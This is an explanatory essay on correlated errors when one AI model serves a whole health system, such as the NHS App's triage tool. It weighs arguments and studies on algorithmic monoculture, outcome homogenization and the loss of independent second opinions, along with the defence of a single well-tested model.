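# Correlated errors when one model serves an entire health system

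## What it means for one model to serve a whole health system

Hospitals and clinics use AI models to sort patients by urgency, read scans, predict who will deteriorate and write up consultations. A shared model is one AI model, or one vendor's version of it, that many hospitals and clinics use for the same task. If a shared model is wrong about a certain kind of patient, it can make the same error at every site that runs it. Errors that occur together in this way are called correlated errors. Engineers have long worried about them in nuclear plants and aircraft, and economists and philosophers have more recently argued about them in hiring. Much of the theory that applies to medicine comes from those fields.

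### The NHS App triage tool

England is building a large example in the NHS App, which patients use to book appointments, order prescriptions and read their health records. A new AI triage tool in the app asks patients about their symptoms, adapts its next questions to their answers, and directs them to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. The app had 41 million registered users in spring 2026, according to mHealthSpot's *NHS App now connects to every hospital in England*. Not all of them will use the tool, since patients can still contact their practice by the old routes. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up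 rollout of app AI triage tool* cites a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of respondents were willing to try it.

The evidence so far comes from one GP practice in Sussex, with 23,000 patients across four sites, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Pulse reported that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had just moved from the telephone to online requests. A shorter phone queue also doesn't show how often the tool sent someone to the wrong place.

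Suppose the tool underrates heart attacks in people who report nausea and exhaustion instead of chest pain, and sends them to a pharmacy. A tired receptionist might make the same mistake, but the receptionist at the next practice might not, and the first one might do better the next day. The tool would tend to repeat the mistake for every patient who typed a similar description, anywhere in England and at any hour. If one app user in 10,000 had such an episode in a year, about 4,100 people across England would be affected. A practice the size of the one in Sussex would see two or three of them at most, too few to give anyone there much reason to suspect the tool.

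A tool could also make the opposite mistake and rate a harmless complaint as serious, which would send people to emergency departments all over the country and fill them all at once.

It is unclear whether a clinician always reviews the tool's answer before the patient acts on it. Clow and Hope, in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, an NHS blog post of May 2026, wrote that AI triage would include clinical review, and HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a clinician reading the tool's summary before anyone contacts the patient. NHS England's announcement is less specific and describes the tool as either directing patients to a service or giving clinicians the information they need to set priorities. A patient whom the tool directs straight to a pharmacy may get there before any clinician has reviewed the case.

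### Errors, independence and monoculture

An error rate is the share of cases that a person or a model gets wrong. In triage, it helps to separate the rate of under-triage (sending a patient to too low a level of care) from the rate of over-triage (too high a level), because a designer can often lower one by letting the other rise. Neither rate is negligible in existing tools. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation of AI triage in the NHS, puts the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48% to 90%.

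Two decision-makers err independently when a mistake by one on a patient makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates, so if each errs on 10% of patients, both err on 1%. If both err on more than 1%, their errors are correlated. The share can reach 10%, in which case they fail on exactly the same patients. A case that both get wrong is called a double fault. In this example, double faults on 3% of patients would show correlation but not its cause, since some patients are hard for everyone. For instance, two radiologists who have never met may both miss the same hairline fracture.

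Whether anyone can observe a double fault depends on how the models are deployed. In a split deployment, different hospitals use different models and only one model assesses each patient, so the other model's conclusion is unknown unless someone runs both on the same records. In a paired deployment, two different models, or a model and an independent clinician, assess every patient, so both judgments are available to compare.

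A paired deployment is exposed to what engineers call common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once, in the same way and from one cause. That is close to the definition in *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. The vocabulary is not quite consistent. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that the items fail in the same way and allows different causes, while its *common cause failures* (2015) requires a single cause. Both of these entries add that such failures make redundancy less effective. A health service that has a triage tool and a GP to review its output has two safeguards on paper, but the patient has only one if the GP sees just the tool's summary and that summary omits the nausea.

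*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the broader term "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) takes the limiting case, in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type, and calls the alternative polyculture. Real health systems fall somewhere between the two. Monoculture describes only who uses which algorithm, so a health system can have one for years without a common-mode failure.

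### The layers at which systems can be the same

Two hospitals can run "the same" AI in quite different senses, and the differences matter because errors can enter at every layer.

The outermost layer is the specification, which defines what the model has to predict and what counts as a right answer. Two firms might separately build alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and both train their models to predict when a doctor ordered antibiotics. Even if the firms share no code, patients whose sepsis was overlooked by doctors count as healthy in both training sets, so both alarms will tend to miss similar patients.

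Sharing at this layer is older than machine learning. NHS 111, England's national urgent-care service by phone and online, uses fixed decision rules, which Shaw and colleagues describe as working through symptoms in a largely linear way. They add that such systems may send patients to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited. So England already has one triage logic for the whole country, with a bias toward higher levels of care. That bias is at least deliberate, and an expert can find it by reading the rules.

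Separate products can also share training data. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) mentions a OneAdvanced triage model that was trained on NHS primary-care data. A competitor's model trained on the same records would have the same gaps, for instance if the records contain little about people who seldom see a GP. Many newer products are also built on a base model, a large general-purpose model that vendors adapt to a narrower task, and two vendors may start from the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research supporting a "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that sharing base models or training data makes it more likely that the same people are turned away everywhere. It also cites work on model multiplicity, which finds that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, so a shared component makes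 shared errors more likely but not certain.

Two sites whose models have identical weights, the numbers fixed by training, will get identical outputs from identical inputs, apart from any randomness built into the product. But hospitals' inputs differ, so the same model can have a different error rate at each one. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The same network scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Part of the reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia,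 against 1.2% of the NIH ones, and the network could tell the hospitals apart from traces in the images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking for disease, scored 0.861.

Local integration covers everything between the model's weights and patient care, including which data fields feed the model, how high a score must be to set off an alarm, and who sees the alarm and on what screen. Hospitals could in principle vary all of this, but a vendor often ships it with the model. The same paper's other case is the sepsis model that Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, distributed through its records system. Hospitals that adopted it took on the same validation assumptions and threshold logic, and much the same interface. In an outside test at Michigan Medicine, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays at the threshold the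 researchers examined. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, so hospitals that copy a threshold also copy that tradeoff.

If a vendor updates the model at every site on the same night, any new fault reaches every site at once, whereas a region-by-region update leaves sites running different versions for a while. Shaw and colleagues note that UK healthcare does not currently use devices that keep learning after installation, whereas some regulatory approaches, such as the change control plans available in the United States, let a manufacturer change software within agreed limits without full reapproval. Under such a plan, a hospital may be running a different version by autumn from the one it tested in spring.

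### How concentrated use is now

Published figures count records systems and products, and so give only an indirect reading of how many hospitals run identical models.

The records system matters because AI usually reaches American wards through it. At the end of 2025, Epic had 43.7% of the US acute care hospital market, up from 42.3% a year before, and 56.9% of hospital beds, according to KLAS Research data in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Its nearest rivals, Oracle Health and Meditech, had 21.9% and 14.7% of hospitals. Epic's share of beds is higher than its share of hospitals because its customers are larger than average. The share of beds is the better guide to how many patients a shared fault could put at risk.

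The best figures on AI itself are older and come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a national survey of non-federal acute care hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records system, up from 66% in 2023. This software scores patients for risks such as deterioration or readmission. Of the hospitals using it, 80% got at least some of it from their records vendor, which works out to about 57% of all hospitals. In overlapping groups, 52% of users got some from other companies and 50% built some themselves. Predictive AI was used by 90% of the market-leading vendor's customers and 50% of other hospitals. Among hospitals with models from their records vendor, 53% used AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those with models only from elsewhere.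 About half of the hospitals approached took part. The survey ran from April to September 2024, so present use is probably higher.

The 57% figure shows that one company's choice of training data or threshold can affect many wards. It does not measure how many hospitals run the same model, because a records vendor can offer many models, and two of its customers may have switched on different ones or set them up differently. Most hospitals also report testing at least some of their models for accuracy.

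AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, are spread over more companies. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) matched hospitals to Epic's list of outside applications and found that 1,744 of 2,784 Epic hospitals (62.6%) had adopted such a tool by June 2025. The count may be slightly too high because it includes hospitals whose parent system was still installing one. Twelve products were on the list, and three of them (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations.

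When a health system's hospitals use several note-taking products instead of sharing one, a single flaw may reach fewer of them. If one product tends to drop a patient's mention of an allergy, hospitals using the others may avoid the error. That protection depends on the products' underlying technology being different, and three brands could in principle run on one company's language model.

England's plans for AI in chest X-rays look similar. *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (Digital Health, June 2026) reported that the tools were available in half of England's NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, and that the government wanted them in every trust by 2029. The plan is for "tools" and names no single product, so every trust would use the same type of product, which might or might not be a monoculture.

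General practice also has a varied market at present. A mid-2025 supplier survey in NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) covered 32 AI products for GPs. Rapid Health's Smart Triage already lets more than a million patients book through the NHS App, and Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reported that over 200 practices and networks used it. The app's own triage tool, by contrast, is one product for the entire country. It is not yet certain that it will be one model in every sense, because the NHS roadmap for the app, as of 22 July 2026, still listed "exploring ways to scale" the tool across England as work in progress.

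### What correlation does to the system's error rate

A standard formula from statistics makes the stakes easier to see. Take n hospitals of equal size. Before a model goes into use, nobody knows exactly what its error rate will turn out to be at each one. Suppose every hospital's rate has the same expected value and the same standard deviation s, which measures how far the rate tends to land from what people expected. Let r be the correlation between any two hospitals' rates. It is 0 if a bad surprise at one hospital is no guide to the next, and 1 if the surprises always match. The variance of the system's average error rate, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

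s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The average is the sum of n rates divided by n, so its variance is 1/n² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different hospitals, each with covariance rs². The variance of the average is therefore (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n², which simplifies to the formula above.

Now let there be 100 hospitals with 10,000 patients each, an expected error rate of 5%, and an s of 1 percentage point.

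| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the system average | Expected errors per million patients | Standard deviation of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 point | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 point | 50,000 | about 5,500 |
| 1 | 1 point | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The expected number of errors is the same in every row, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are correlated. Correlation alone widens the range of outcomes without changing the average. An outcome two standard deviations worse than expected means 52,000 errors at r = 0, about 61,000 at r = 0.3 and 70,000 at r = 1. A shared model can also do better than expected everywhere, and an outcome two standard deviations better means 48,000 errors at r = 0, about 39,000 at r = 0.3 and 30,000 at r = 1.

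Once some correlation is present, adding hospitals does little to reduce the uncertainty, because only the part specific to each site averages out. At r = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.61 points with ten hospitals and 0.55 with a hundred, and it would still be 0.55 with ten thousand.

Whether a wider range is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If 70,000 errors do 1.4 times the harm of 50,000, a planner who cares only about expected harm has no reason to prefer a narrower range. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), a study of farming, makes costs depend on the square of the aggregate imbalance, so a model that leads every farm to over-fertilise at once does more damage than scattered mistakes of the same size. Harm in emergency departments plausibly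 grows this way too, because one overfull department can divert ambulances to its neighbours, but not if errors by the same triage tool have filled them as well.

The example also assumes that the shared model and its alternatives are equally accurate. If the shared model is more accurate, the expected number of errors falls, which may outweigh the wider range. The value of r describes error rates, not which patients the errors affect. Two hospitals can have the same error rate while failing different patients, and 50,000 errors concentrated in one group are a different problem from 50,000 spread across all patients. The X-ray experiment suggests that r can be below 1 even when hospitals use identical weights, and r is probably above 0 for separate models with similar training data.

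### Three positions

The view that sharing a model is a hazard in itself is based on work by Kleinberg and Raghavan. In their model of hiring, two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm and still choose worse candidates on average than if both had relied on independent human judgement, even without an unexpected shock. The opposing view, that one well-tested model is safer than many, draws on Hedden and Raghavan (Manish Raghavan co-wrote both papers), who argue that the most common objections to monoculture fail, that the better ones are not decisive, and that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. Safety engineers hold that independence between models must be designed and tested, since buying two products does not ensure it. The disagreement is largely about factual questions: whether different models fail on different patients,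 whether clinicians catch a shared model's mistakes, and whether people find and repair a shared fault sooner than many separate ones. The answers determine whether a rule requiring diversity would improve safety enough to be worthwhile.

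## The case that a shared model is a hazard in itself

People who regard a shared model as a hazard in itself argue that it can do harm even when it works as designed, is more accurate than whatever it replaced, and has no bias against any group. This goes further than the common worry that the model will one day fail unexpectedly. Part of their case comes from economics and concerns the overall quality of decisions. The rest concerns people who get the wrong answer everywhere they seek care.

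### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse choices

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the point about quality for a small hiring market. Two firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm that uses it.

The same arithmetic applies to patients. Suppose two hospitals each run a home-support program with one free place, and three patients could use a place. Patient A would benefit by 3 units, B by 2 and C by 1, but the hospitals can only estimate this order. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of patients it puts in the wrong order. In this example, each misordered pair halves the ranking's relative probability.

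| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 |

The program that chooses first gets A with probability 12/21, B with probability 6/21 and C with probability 3/21, for an expected benefit of 2.43. If both programs use one shared ranking, the other program gets the patient ranked second. A and C are equally likely to be second, so that program's expected benefit is exactly 2 and the total for both programs is 4.43. If the programs make separate rankings of the same accuracy, the one that chooses later has an expected benefit of 2.05, and the total rises to 4.48.

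A fresh ranking helps only when the first choice is B. When the first choice is A or C, the fresh and shared rankings do equally well with the two remaining patients. A shared ranking with B on top puts A above C in 2 cases out of 3 (67%), while a fresh ranking does so in 16 out of 21 (76%). The shared ranking is already wrong about A, and it is more likely than a fresh one to be wrong about A again.

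So far the shared ranking has been no more accurate than the separate ones. Now suppose a vendor offers a more accurate one, in which each misordered pair divides the weight by 2.2 instead of 2. It puts A first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the programs' own rankings. Each program can then expect the following benefit, averaged over which program chooses first.

| | Other program ranks for itself | Other program uses the vendor's ranking |
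|---|---|---|
| Program ranks for itself | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Program uses the vendor's ranking | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each program gains by using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other program does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 2.239, slightly less than the 2.241 it started with. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The combined benefit would be highest, at 4.51, if exactly one program adopted the ranking.

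Their theorem applies under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the runner-up in that ranking. Second, a firm that chooses after a rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt, even though they would do better in total by using their own.

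The proof starts with a shared ranking that is exactly as accurate as the firms' own, in which case sharing is worse than ranking separately. It then raises the shared ranking's accuracy until a firm whose rival already uses it is indifferent between joining and holding out. At that point, two firms that share each do only as well as a lone holdout would. But a holdout does worse when its rival uses the better ranking than when its rival ranks for itself, so both firms are worse off sharing than if each had used its own ranking.

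The loss from sharing can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan put it at about 4% in an example with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. The Mallows model always meets their conditions, but some other standard models do not, and in one of them (Plackett–Luce) sharing makes no difference. In the example of the two programs, the trap exists only if the vendor's ranking puts A first between roughly 59% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both programs gain from sharing the ranking.

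The result also depends on scarcity, since the later program loses out only because the earlier one has taken a patient. That applies to filling places in a support program or clinical trial, but not to most diagnosis and triage, where a correct decision at one hospital doesn't affect the next hospital's patients. The theorem does show that a buyer can't assume a tool that is accurate at one site will benefit the whole system, but by itself it gives little reason to worry about a shared X-ray reader.

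### When every model fails the same person

The other part of the case doesn't need scarcity. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the name "outcome homogenization" to the situation in which the same people get the same bad result from every decision-maker they meet. They measured it by dividing how often this happens by how often it would happen if the models erred independently:

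H = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (product of the models' failure rates).

H is 1 if errors are independent. In the earlier example of two decision-makers with 10% error rates, H is 3 if both fail in 3% of cases, and 10 if they fail exactly the same patients. For two identical models with a 2% failure rate, H is 50, so H can be high even when the models fail few patients. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a measure with this property because they thought good overall accuracy could lead people to overlook the few whom every system fails.

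They then tested the component-sharing hypothesis, that shared components raise H. The data included 1,000 German loan contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Each model had its own task. With the census data, for instance, one predicted whether a person had a job and another whether the person had health insurance. In one arm, all the models learned from the same people, and in the other they learned from separate samples of the same population. H was generally, though not always, higher when the models had learned from the same people, and the gap closed as the training sets grew. Error rates were nearly the same in both arms, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference.

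H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. A hospital that compares error rates between groups, as fairness audits usually do, could therefore find nothing wrong while the same individuals keep getting bad results.

Bommasani and colleagues built models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some from a base model called CLIP. To their surprise, the models built from scratch had the highest H, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They suspected that CLIP's much broader training had kept the other models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. On text, H was highest when developers left the base model's parameters untouched and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged gave about the same H as one that adjusted all of them. The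 number of parameters that two medical products share may therefore be a poor guide to how often they will fail the same patients.

In most of these experiments the models had different tasks, and none of the tasks was medical. Two sepsis alarms trained on the same records would share a task as well as training data, which might make their errors more alike, but the experiments did not test that.

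Later theory clarifies when shared data causes shared failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points out that if a rare group makes up a share p of all patients, a training set of N records has a (1 − p)^N chance of including nobody from the group. For a group of 1 in 10,000 patients and a set of 10,000 records, that chance is 37%. When the group is missing, none of the models trained on those records will have any evidence about it, however many vendors build them. Other errors come from randomness in training. For these errors, retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets the patient right, and for some learning methods the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

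The same formula suggests that broader data may be a better remedy than more vendors. If three vendors each collect 10,000 records of their own, there is a 5% chance that all three miss the group. A single vendor with all 30,000 records has the same chance of missing it. But each of the three smaller sets has a 37% chance of missing it, which matters a great deal to a patient whose care involves only one of the models.

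### Commercial systems and skin images

Bommasani and colleagues had built their own models. A year later, a group with several of the same members examined commercial systems. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022. The products recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, and positive or negative opinions in text. For each task, three companies' systems had processed the same data, and the audit covered eleven datasets in all.

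In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, for example, they got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. With independent errors, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%.

By these numbers, if everyone had moved to the most accurate of the three systems, the share of recordings that every available system got wrong would have risen from 12.9% to 21.7%, because only one system would be left. Assuming users had been spread evenly across the three before the move, their average error rate would have fallen from 31.6% to 21.7%. Such a move hurts people who can try several systems but usually helps those who use only one.

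Improving one company's system corrected few of the cases that every system got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors the improved system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's opinion tool reduced its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It corrected 78 cases that all three systems had gotten wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that its two competitors were already getting wrong.

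The study's medical dataset was much smaller, with 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been biopsied to establish which were malignant. Toups and colleagues compared two well-known models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists. Both pairs were wrong on the same images more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was larger for the dermatologists. Both dermatologists misjudged 155 images, or 24%. They were both right on 356 and split on 145, so their error rates averaged 35%. With that average and independent errors, they would both have been wrong on at most 12%.

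This comparison weakens the case against shared models, because it suggests that human doctors' errors are less independent than the theory tends to assume. But the case gains some support from the fact that the models' tendency to fail together varied with skin tone, while the doctors' did not vary significantly. Compared with what would be expected if their errors were independent, the two models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Poor photographs probably don't explain this, since other dermatologists had rated the images and found no significant difference in quality between skin tones. The comparison covered only two models, two doctors and 656 images, so it gives reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere but is too small to establish it.

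Toups and colleagues could not tell how much shared components contributed to the joint failures, because the companies disclosed little about how they built their products. Some cases may just be hard for everyone. On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the 155 that both got wrong, the models' results were more alike than on the images as a whole. But to explain the commercial results by difficulty alone, the researchers had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered extreme.

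Later work has made that explanation more plausible but has not settled the matter. Researchers judge whether models agree too often by comparing them with a null model, which predicts how often they would agree if they were independent. The simplest null model accounts for each model's accuracy but treats all cases as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) added question difficulty to the null model and reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 exam questions. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than the new null model predicted.

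Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so their method can miss a blind spot that all the models share. The questions in it look hard, and the models' shared errors look like the result of that difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked almost independent, and the correlation appeared only when they included other companies' models. They could not tell whether the 72 models were independent or so alike that the method hid the correlation.

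Toups and colleagues observed that a patient whom every model fails is equally badly off under either explanation. But the explanation matters to a health service considering buying a second model. A second model will miss most of these cases too if they are hard for any reader, but one trained on different data might catch them if the cause is a gap in shared training data.

### Losing the second opinion

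When one model fails a person, they can sometimes look elsewhere, for instance by asking another doctor. Toups and colleagues stressed that they no longer have this option if every model fails them. This may be the most persuasive part of the case in medicine, because patients and doctors often rely on second opinions when the stakes are high.

If a reader misses a disease in 2% of the patients who have it, two readers whose errors are independent will both miss it in 0.04% of them (0.02 × 0.02), or 40 in 100,000. A deterministic model with the same 2% miss rate will miss the same patients if it reads the same scans again, so two readings still miss 2,000 in 100,000.

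A second reading by the same model can also mislead people. Two negative results from independent readers are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a tenth of patients have the disease, and each reader misses 2% of cases and never raises a false alarm. About 1 patient in 450 still has the disease after one negative result, and about 1 in 22,500 after two independent ones. A doctor who doesn't know that both hospitals use the same model might assume the lower risk when the higher one is correct, and so underestimate it by a factor of about 50.

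Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. In the commercial datasets, the share of cases that all three systems got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best system. If the same proportion held here, two different models would both miss about 1% of patients. That is 25 times as many as if their errors were independent, and half as many as if the same model read each case twice. Medical models may not follow this pattern, and a second reader that catches more disease may also raise more false alarms.

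A recent medical test is less encouraging. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, 32 cases from real patients, most with X-rays or other scans. They chose each case because it contained something they expected to mislead a model. No system passed more than 8 of the 32. All seven failed the same 11 cases, whereas their individual pass rates would imply about 6 shared failures if they had failed independently. On average, two systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, against an expected 66.8%. Every system missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and most of the systems picked the same wrong answer on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

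A patient who took one of these cases from one chatbot to another would often have got the same bad advice. But the test can't show how often that happens with ordinary patients, because Sharma and colleagues chose difficult cases. Six of the scenarios appear twice, in different question formats, so the 32 cases represent fewer than 32 separate problems. The project has links to a company, FutrBridge, and invites AI developers to have their models evaluated on its 28 unpublished cases.

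The second-opinion argument also depends on someone asking for the second opinion. A paired deployment gives every patient one automatically, but in a split deployment the patient has to go to another hospital, and a patient who has been wrongly reassured may see no reason to. If the symptoms get worse and the patient does go, a different model there might give a different answer. If both hospitals share a model, correcting the error depends on new symptoms, a better scan or a clinician who disagrees.

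### The moral objection to consistent exclusion

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the Bommasani and Toups studies, made the moral argument in 2022 with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel also co-wrote, summarises Creel and Hellman's claim that systemic exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even if overall accuracy is high.

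Creel and Hellman don't think a single employer wrongs applicants merely by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, such as the font on their résumés. Employers may pursue their own aims, and they have no general duty to do so efficiently. But if every employer uses software with the same arbitrary rule, the applicants it rejects lose access to a whole area of working life. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule does help employers find good workers, that may not be enough to justify the harm.

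The objection applies even if the model isn't biased against a recognised group. A model can learn an accidental pattern from its training data. For instance, if the few patients in the data who took a certain combination of drugs all had trivial complaints, the model may give a low priority to everyone who takes that combination. These patients have no common race, sex or age, so a fairness audit would probably not treat them as a group. Yet each could get the same low priority at every clinic and on every visit.

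The argument needs some adjustment for medicine because a hospital, unlike an employer, has a duty to serve the interests of the people it assesses. Even a single arbitrary refusal of care can wrong a patient, so the moral difference between one bad decision and a thousand is smaller than in hiring. With a shared model, the patient also can't escape the error by going somewhere else.

In another respect the argument is stronger in medicine, because the number of correct diagnoses is not fixed. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since argued that people whom a single algorithm shuts out could reasonably reject the arrangement if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it onto others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms there are. This reply also applies to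 places in a support program, but not to diagnoses. If a second model finds a cancer that the first one missed, no other patient has to lose a diagnosis as a result.

Jain and colleagues turned the objection into a standard for judging whole systems. They used the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach something they value. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if an unfavourable decision is hard to get around. They argued that severe bottlenecks deserve attention even when the decisions are accurate and well justified. They counted healthcare among the fields where monoculture is growing, partly because medical algorithms in the United States have relied disproportionately on data from hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York.

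By this standard, the NHS App's triage tool will affect a great many people, but how strict it is depends on the alternatives. It is much less strict if a patient who disagrees with it can phone the practice and speak to someone who hasn't seen its answer, and stricter if the receptionist types the same symptoms into the same tool.

Jain and colleagues distinguished variety in the components, criteria, decision process or decision-makers from variety in who ends up getting what they need. In their view, only the last is essential, and the others are useful so far as they bring it about. Several vendors would fail this standard if their products turned away the same people. A single algorithm could meet it, as in their imagined society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. A hospital group that replaces one triage vendor with three meets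 the standard only if patients whom one product misjudges tend to get the right answer from another and have some way of reaching it.

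## The case that one good model is safer than many

Defenders of a shared model accept that it can fail the same patient everywhere, but they question whether patients would do any better with several models or with doctors deciding separately. Hedden and Raghavan have developed the argument furthest, although they write mainly about hiring and leave medicine to future work. They still accept the 2021 theorem on harmful adoption, which Raghavan helped prove, but they think critics have concluded too much from results like it. Medicine adds its own argument, since health researchers have spent fifty years trying to reduce differences between doctors.

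### Who goes without when places are fixed

The most common objection to monoculture is that it shuts people out of every opportunity at once. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a rejection by one firm doesn't imply a rejection by all, even if every firm uses the same ranking, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up tops the second firm's list. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without, no matter how many algorithms the firms use.

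*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and applicants and a fixed number of places. Peng and Garg found that a shared algorithm changes who goes without a place. A strong applicant who gets one unlucky score has other chances if firms make separate estimates, but if they share an estimate, that score is enough to exclude the applicant, and a weaker one with a lucky score gets the place. A shared algorithm is therefore more likely to exclude people whom firms would have chosen if they had perfect information. However, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all. Peng and Garg add that their results don't address the worry that a shared algorithm could spread racial or social bias.

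Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group is excluded depends on the available algorithms. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. They also think discrimination is easier to find under monoculture, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

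A critic could still object that a shared algorithm will exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer with an example of two firms, each hiring one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B is still left without a job. If the firms shared a ranking, only the last-ranked candidate would go without a job, so whenever a different person ranked last, a different person would be excluded. This helps only if the algorithm responds to changes in people's circumstances, which Hedden and Raghavan expect of any decent one. A medical model that gives low scores to patients with thin records might keep doing so for years, because patients with low scores get little care and their records stay thin.

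### Separate estimates and pooled ones

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that many algorithms bring more information to a decision than one. Peng and Garg proved a strong version of this claim for hiring. As the number of firms grows, firms with separate estimates end up hiring almost only the best candidates, however noisy each estimate is. An applicant needs only one score high enough to be hired, and with enough independent scores, a stronger applicant's highest score nearly always beats a weaker applicant's. The proof requires very large errors to be rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that when large errors are common, the highest score is mostly luck and the firms choose no better than at random.

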